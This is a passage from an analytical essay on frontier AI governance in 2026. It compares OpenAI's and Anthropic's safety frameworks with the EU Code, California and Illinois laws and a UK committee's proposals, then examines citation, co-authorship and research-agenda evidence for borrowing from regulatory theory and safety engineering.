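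ISO 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections, and an outside body can certify the result. NIST's framework, also from 2023, is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both apply to any organisation that uses AI, so they contain little about catastrophes. OpenAI's document names both, which is a documented link to the tradition of management standards, but OpenAI had a legal reason to name something because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use such standards. OpenAI doesn't claim in the document to be certified under ISO 42001.

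OpenAI uses the safety engineers' term "residual risk" and says it will not deploy a model if that risk is too high. It sets three capability tiers in each of three areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model in the highest cyber tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, which addresses the main weakness of the cyber safety case template. It also records why the risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding, which the EU Code asks for in almost the same words.

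The document falls short of the Code in two places, at least in its public form. The Code requires measurable tiers for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation such as election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and lists no tiers. The company may be right that monitoring after release is a better safeguard here than testing, but the Code makes no exception for that reason.

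The other gap is that OpenAI does not fully specify who is responsible for what. It assigns oversight in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary and mentions legal and compliance reviews. But it does not name an executive responsible for the risk or mention a chief risk officer or internal audit, and it refers readers to another company policy for more detail. The AI Office receives the full framework, so it may have seen names that the public has not.

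OpenAI keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, an older policy that may go further than the law requires. It has good reason to do this, because SB 53 obliges developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Commitments in the legal document are therefore enforceable, while OpenAI remains free to change the others. Other developers have the same incentive to keep their legal frameworks modest, a known risk of letting companies write their own rules.

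Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, and the August edition comes very close to a safety case.

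The EU Code, which Anthropic signed in 2025, restores part of that pledge. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, whatever their competitors are doing, though Anthropic itself judges whether its own models meet that condition.

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a law that would bind its rivals as well as itself. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a power to block or reverse a release. The company's accompanying proposal would have an independent evaluator read the unredacted risk report, test the developer's best models, and publish any disagreement with the report's main conclusions. The evaluator would be the critical reader that both safety cases and the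 Illinois audit need. Because the rules would apply to its rivals too, they would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than a unilateral pause would.

### Britain's ten gaps

The country that gave frontier AI its safety case and ALARP has no comparable law. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers and Law lists the ten weaknesses that the committee found in British safeguards:

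- Nobody has defined unacceptable harms or set risk thresholds.
- The government has no statutory power to access models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
- Developers don't have to submit a safety assessment to independent scrutiny before deploying a high-risk system.
- They don't have to report incidents and near misses.
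- No authority can restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
- Safeguards are too weak for models whose release is irreversible.
- Liability and routes to redress are inadequate.
- Whistleblowers lack protection.

The first and fifth correspond to risk thresholds and safety cases. The committee wanted ministers to decide what risk society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the result. British safety law similarly leaves the political choice to politicians, as would a regulatory market. The regulator could pause dangerous training runs as well as delay releases. The York engineers had complained in March that AI safety cases start too late, and the committee likewise wanted safeguards to apply during development. The July breach alone would have been enough reason for the committee to reach this conclusion, even if it had not read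 the engineers' work.

The committee also proposed duties to prevent harm. Britain has imposed general duties of this kind on employers since 1974, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A bill would have to settle whether to include that limit, since an unqualified duty could forbid almost any frontier model. If the limit were included, somebody would have to judge whether a risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) without a good estimate of the risk.

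The committee heard from developers, who said they would not release unsafe models, and from former employees, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage people from speaking up. MPs noticed that each developer applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold. The Society for Computers and Law's account does not name the witnesses or mention any safety engineers among them, so it shows only that the recommendations resemble the research. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply would be due in January 2027.

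### Duties in force and duties to come

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code as one way to comply | In force, and the Commission can enforce it | Yearly reassessment of each signatory's framework |
| California SB 53 | In force | None scheduled |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, starts January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, starts January 2027 | Criteria for verifiers by January 2028, for voluntary use |
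| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Introduction in Congress |
| British AI Safety and Security Bill | Committee's recommendation | Government's reply |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois framework duty starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date as 2028, when the audits also begin. The date makes little difference to a developer that already publishes a framework for California.

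OpenAI's framework is evidence that a developer has written the kind of document these laws require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers other developers a model text based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. An earlier METR proposal had inspired the companies' voluntary policies, so the idea has gone from an AI safety group to developers, then into law, and back to developers as a template. That path is easier to document than that of anything borrowed from banking or nuclear power.

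A published framework is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a test could delay or stop a launch, because the framework would not show that the company had skipped the test. Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, finding a skipped test will depend on the AI Office, California's attorney general, the evaluators whom developers choose to let in, and employees willing to report it.

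## Did citations, collaboration and research agendas change?

New laws are weak evidence that AI governance research changed, because a legislature can require AI companies to hire auditors even if no AI researcher has read about auditing. Reference lists, author lists and research agendas are better evidence, but few people have studied them.

### What would count as change

Shared vocabulary is the easiest change to detect, because anyone can search titles for "safety case" or "internal audit". But it is weak evidence of influence unless both fields use the terms in the same sense.

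Citation habits changed only if a larger share of papers came to cite regulatory theory or safety science. The number of such papers would rise in a growing field even if habits stayed the same. Suppose 20 papers on frontier AI governance appear in one year and 2 of them cite a work of safety engineering. Four years later, 200 papers appear and 20 of them cite one. The number has grown tenfold, but the share is still 10%, so a typical author is no more likely to cite safety engineering than before.

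Joint authorship here means that someone with a record in regulatory theory or safety science writes with AI researchers. One such paper may result from a chance meeting at a conference, so many such papers over time, by people who don't all know each other, are better evidence of collaboration between the fields. Researchers have changed their practice if they ask different questions or check their claims differently. A research agenda is only indirect evidence of such a change, because it lists what its authors hope other people will study.

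A citation index counts a source equally whether a paper's argument depends on it or barely uses it. Clymer and colleagues introduced safety cases as a method that six British industries use, and cited a 2016 article by Sujan and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues cited the same article and two others to make a similar point, in a passage that Feakins and colleagues quote. Those citations show that the method has a history, but neither paper's argument would change much without them. In *From Principles to Rules*, by contrast, Schuett and colleagues relied on Christopher Decker's comparison of rules and principles as their starting point.

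### Citations

No study seems to have counted how often papers on frontier AI governance and journals of regulation or safety science cite each other. Such a study may exist outside the preprint literature, where most of this field publishes.

Citations between fields can be traced, as *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) does for branches of AI and other disciplines. About 20 per cent of the literature that AI and machine-learning papers cite comes from engineering, including control and systems engineering. For computer vision the share is over 40 per cent, and aerospace engineering is one of the main sources. But these categories are too broad to show whether AI researchers learned from safety engineers, because aerospace engineering could include both an article on cleaning up satellite images and one on why aircraft crash.

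In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and they added papers by following up 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 results and labelled each by the risk it addressed and the kind of method it proposed. They found close parallels with established fields. For example, research on training an agent without letting it break set limits resembles control engineering, and research on classifiers that tolerate bad data resembles reliability engineering.

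Similar methods in two fields are weak evidence that one borrowed from the other. Someone who makes an image classifier cope with mislabelled photographs may be doing what a reliability engineer does without having read any reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded how often others had cited each paper but did not analyse which disciplines the papers cited. Their search terms covered safety, robustness and alignment but not law or regulation, and they finished searching four months before Clymer and colleagues published their paper on safety cases.

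In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish two views of AI safety: that it is whatever research prevents harm from AI, and that it is a branch of safety engineering. Some existing work fits the second view because it identifies and analyses hazards, but that view excludes projects that the first would include. Either view could be correct even if AI researchers had never borrowed anything from engineers.

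Research on safety cases offers some direct evidence. The York researchers listed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI, and Feakins and colleagues report that every article on the list draws in some form on the methods or literature of safety-critical industries. The influence of safety science therefore extends to the works this research cites. They did not record which engineering works each document cites, or how many, so the list can't show whether engagement with the older literature grew. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a systematic review of the wider literature, doesn't show this either, because it was designed to collect reusable arguments and leaves out governance research with no clear link to safety cases.

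The York researchers also noticed how the idea reached a wider audience. The 2025 International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities from the same year, both define safety cases by citing two 2024 AI papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. Those papers' references lead back to the British defence standard behind them, so a study that counted only direct citations would miss the standard's connection to the two international documents.

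Indirect borrowing can also spread a disputed reading. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report cited Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of adding risk cases, which the York researchers dispute. Readers who don't know the engineering literature could easily take the idea for standard practice.

### Who writes with whom

The largest study of collaboration concerns a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety (which they define to include alignment, robustness and catastrophic risk) or ethics (fairness, accountability and present harms, among other topics). They built a network linking coauthors, leaving out people with only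 one paper, and measured its homophily, the tendency of researchers to write with others in their own field.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, measured in a network as the share of links that join two members of the same group. Suppose that, of 100 collaborations, 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 are between two ethics researchers, and 17 are between one of each. Homophily is then 83 per cent, because 83 of the 100 stay within a group. The figure for each group alone is lower. Safety researchers take part in 64 collaborations, of which 47 (73 per cent) are with each other, and ethics researchers take part in 53, of which 36 (68 per cent) are with each other. If the same people had chosen partners regardless of field, about 51 of the 100 collaborations would have stayed within a group.

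I chose these numbers to match Roytburg and Miller's results, which were 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The example has no researchers who work on both subjects, but in the real network 51 per cent of authors had papers that matched keywords from both lists. The three published figures fit a network with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned these authors to one side or left them out. Either choice makes the two communities look more distinct than they are.

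They also state in the abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the results table covers authors, not papers. In that table, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking someone in safety to someone in ethics.

Nearly all of this concentration would exist without any division between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, they still got 86.4 per cent, because most co-authorship networks depend on a few people with many collaborators, such as professors with large laboratories. A better sign of division is the share of pairs of safety and ethics researchers connected by a chain of co-authors within five steps, which is 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

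None of these figures measures ties to law or safety engineering. The data cover 12 conferences, none of them on safety engineering, and no law journals, so an article in *Risk Analysis* by a GovAI lawyer and a York engineer would not be counted. Roytburg and Miller also drew on regulatory literature when they chose their ethics keywords. A paper on regulating dangerous models could therefore count as a bridge between safety and ethics even if its authors had no contact with ethicists.

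In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined another division, between companies and universities. They collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper by author affiliation, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

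They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "audit", "model cards" and "evaluation standards", and found the equivalent of 22 papers, or 0.4 per cent of the 5,105 papers on generative AI, counted in the same way. They also found that company research paid little attention to what happens after release, with a few notable exceptions that included *Frontier AI Regulation* and work on regulatory markets. The subjects borrowed from regulatory theory and safety science were therefore marginal at the companies and universities that do much of the technical work. But the 11 institutions did not include GovAI or York, so the sample leaves out many of the people who did the borrowing.

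Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities, although experts constantly move between the two. Co-authorship data don't capture the knowledge that spreads when people change jobs. A safety engineer who joins an AI company, for example, may teach her new colleagues more about hazard analysis than a joint paper would.

### The same few names

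Of the 13 documents on the York list, 11 name their authors, who number 36 in all. Five of these people (Tomek Korbak, Geoffrey Irving, Marie Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and Joshua Clymer) wrote nine of the 11 between them. Korbak and Irving are each named on five documents. Feakins and colleagues list GovAI as the source of two documents and do not list a university engineering department as the source of any.

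This is partly because they chose documents from AISI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the AI companies, along with work that the International AI Safety Report had cited. Irving led research at AISI, so his name was bound to recur, and a list of documents from AI organisations was unlikely to include many by safety engineers.

Jonas Schuett is another recurring author in the wider set of borrowings, beyond safety cases. He wrote or co-wrote ten of the best-known papers, on subjects that otherwise have little in common.

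| Borrowing | Papers with Schuett as an author | Examples without him |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory theory | *Legal Priorities Research*, *Frontier AI Regulation*, *From Principles to Rules* | Hadfield and Clark on regulatory markets, Weil on liability, Coglianese and Crum on planning duties |
| Three lines and internal audit | His two papers on these subjects, and the survey of 51 experts | Gomez and colleagues on how to set up an audit team |
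| Risk assessment | *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* | Hendrycks and Mazeika on existential risk, Mylius on STPA, SaferAI's framework and risk models |
| Studies of other industries | None | Karnofsky's case studies, *Safe before sale*, *Catching bugs* |
| Safety cases | *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the cyber risk template | Clymer and colleagues on types of argument |

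Leonie Koessler and Markus Anderljung, who both worked with him at GovAI, each co-wrote at least four of the ten. "Best-known" is a matter of judgement, and a systematic search would find more papers for the right-hand column. But it probably wouldn't remove the pattern in the middle column, where a lawyer who helped found the Legal Priorities Project went on to work on bank governance, then risk assessment, then safety engineering.

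Someone who reads across disciplines can help a young field a great deal. A person who has read about both bank auditors and safety cases, for example, can see that a safety case needs an independent reviewer and that internal audit might supply one. But a field that learns about several disciplines through a few people risks inheriting their choices of what to read. Although Schuett and his colleagues read widely, an engineer who had spent 20 years certifying aircraft would probably have chosen different techniques.

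Lawyers have also come to work on frontier AI by other routes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised California's governor on regulation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The 23 authors include the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song, the law professors Daniel Ho and Jonathan Zittrain, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They wrote as a state working group backed by its own institutions, and none of the GovAI researchers in the table was an author. They also thanked early readers in law and engineering, although "engineering" could mean any branch.

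Safety engineering has fewer joint papers of this kind. Heidy Khlaaf wrote a hazard analysis framework with OpenAI staff in 2022, but engineers wrote most of the later engineering work on frontier AI with other engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their critiques together, and researchers mainly at York wrote the BIG argument. Engineers criticised AI safety cases after publication more often than they helped to write them, although the arguments would have been easier to change during drafting.

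### What the agendas ask for

Research agendas changed more clearly than author lists did. Across four documents published over eight years, the questions moved from relations between states towards inspecting companies.

| Document | How it divides the subject | Trace of the older disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) | Technical landscape, AI politics, ideal governance | Perrow in a footnote, but neither discipline on the lists of fields whose help Dafoe wanted |
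| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) | Assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation, monitoring of the whole industry | Tasks that inspectors and auditors carry out in other industries |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, keeping control after release | Safety cases, and "defence in depth", a term nuclear engineers use for layers of protection |
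| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Capabilities, risks, risk management | A whole chapter on managing risk, with safety engineers among the contributors |

Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues organised *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* around what a government or auditor must be able to do. If a law limits a model's capabilities, for instance, someone has to get access to the model, test it, and verify that the company is running the version that passed. Regulators in older industries have long had to do similar work. The researchers may have drawn on reading about those regulators, or they may have just thought about what enforcing an AI law would involve.

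In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised existing research for governments and made no policy recommendations, so the report is not strictly a research agenda. Its contents page still shows what they thought governments needed to know. The chapter on risk management takes up 50 of the 130 pages in the three main chapters, and 15 of those 50 cover companies' risk management practices. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence.

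The credits include people from both regulatory theory and safety science. John McDermid of York, a safety engineer, was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions. Shalaleh Rismani, one of four core writers in 2026, had earlier studied how well safety engineering frameworks suit machine learning. Roel Dobbe, who had criticized the 2025 edition, and Simon Mylius, who had applied STPA to AI agents, were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the study of Canadian pathogen laboratories, was in the writing group.

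The number of civil society organisations that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* also grew, from 19 for the 2025 edition to 30 a year later. The 12 newcomers included the Institute for Law & AI and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. But two centres for law and innovation had already reviewed the 2025 edition, as had Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, so the additions may just reflect a longer list. A reviewer's comments may also have no effect on the final text, because the writers decide which ones to use.

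Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. This moved the report further from AI ethics, even as it gave a large share of its space to risk management. This is another reason not to substitute Roytburg and Miller's figures for a study of law and safety engineering, because a field can move closer to some disciplines while moving away from others.

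### What the older disciplines published on AI

If the fields were integrating, specialists in regulation and safety would also publish research on frontier AI in their own journals, such as *Safety Science*, *Risk Analysis* and *Regulation & Governance*. Nobody seems to have published a count of these journals' articles on the subject.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, come nearest. In October 2024 they searched the Web of Science, a large index of journals, for research on uses of AI that the Act bans or treats as high-risk, such as facial recognition and the assessment of students. They found 510 relevant papers. *Sustainability* published the most (14), followed by *Computer Law & Security Review* (12). None of the three journals is in their table of the 14 that published the most.

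This absence is only weak evidence that the journals ignored AI. The 14 journals in the table published 87 of the 510 papers, and the lowest count was four, so each missing journal could have published a few and still not made the table. The search was also about particular uses of AI rather than frontier models, and the most prominent keywords were education, ethics and ChatGPT.

Juric and colleagues named *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2020 as one of the journals that published on AI policy, so its prominence is not new either. Technology lawyers were studying AI before frontier AI governance became a field, and they seem to have kept publishing in the same journal.

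Byeong-Je Kim, the first author of the EU study, works in a division of nuclear engineering, and the second author works at a railway research institute, so people from industries with long safety traditions had taken up AI governance. But Kim and colleagues used their expertise in text analysis, not reactor safety, so an affiliation alone doesn't show what an author brought to the subject.

*Risk Analysis* has published at least two papers on the borrowed methods, Schuett's on internal audit and Coglianese and Crum's on planning duties, so an AI governance researcher and a scholar of regulation have both reached readers who specialise in risk. Two papers are too few to show a trend, but publishing in a risk journal is better evidence of contact between the fields than citing risk research in a footnote.

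Safety engineers have also started to publish where AI safety researchers will see their work. Feakins and colleagues presented their critique at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, the same community that Roytburg and Miller addressed. Phillip Morgan, one of the three York authors, works at the university's law school, so the paper connects law with both safety engineering and AI.

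Judging by the titles and publishers, 54 of the 85 entries in their reference list concern AI, machine learning or autonomous systems, and the other 31 are mostly about safety in other industries. They cite company policies, model documentation and blog posts as well as papers, which suggests they did more than skim the field. Three of the entries are articles from *Safety Science*, published in 2017 and 2020. None of these is about AI, so even specialists writing about frontier AI took their AI sources from elsewhere.

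Publication speed may be part of the reason. AI researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it, whereas a safety journal may take a year to review one. By then, a new model may have made the paper's examples obsolete. Engineers who want to influence a developer's next safety case therefore have good reason to publish a preprint or speak at an AI conference, so a search limited to safety journals would underestimate how much they work on AI.

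### Integration, brokers or borrowed vocabulary

These records are consistent with three explanations. The disciplines may be integrating permanently, the links between them may depend on a few intermediaries, or AI researchers may have borrowed little more than vocabulary.

The idea that the field borrowed only vocabulary is the weakest explanation for the research papers. Mylius, for example, applied STPA instead of just adopting the term. The idea better fits some terms, such as "red teaming", whose change in meaning Khlaaf described. It also fits readers who know safety cases only from general reports that define them using AI papers.

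One way to test the importance of brokers is to remove them, as Roytburg and Miller did with the best-connected authors in their network. If all the safety case papers by the five most frequent authors on the York list were removed, only two of the 11 papers with named authors would remain. But this exaggerates the five authors' importance, because their co-authors might have written similar papers without them. AISI had made safety cases part of its research agenda and would still have needed someone to do the work.

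The work on internal audit depended more on one person, Schuett, who wrote both founding papers alone. There is little sign that anyone else was about to write them. The work became less dependent on him in 2025, when Gomez and colleagues took up the subject for a different organisation.

The evidence for lasting integration is stronger in law than in safety engineering. Legal scholars have written with AI researchers since at least 2019, when Hadfield and Clark proposed regulatory markets, and the California report shows that governments, as well as friendships, can lead to such collaboration. Safety engineers now read the AI literature closely and advise on major reports, but they still write about AI safety researchers more often than they coauthor work with them.

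York may change this by training people who know both fields. Feakins belongs to a centre there that trains doctoral students in safe AI with British government research funding. A graduate who can both write a hazard log and test a language model would not need an intermediary between the two disciplines. The first few graduates would barely affect citation counts, but an AI company could hire one before its next training run.
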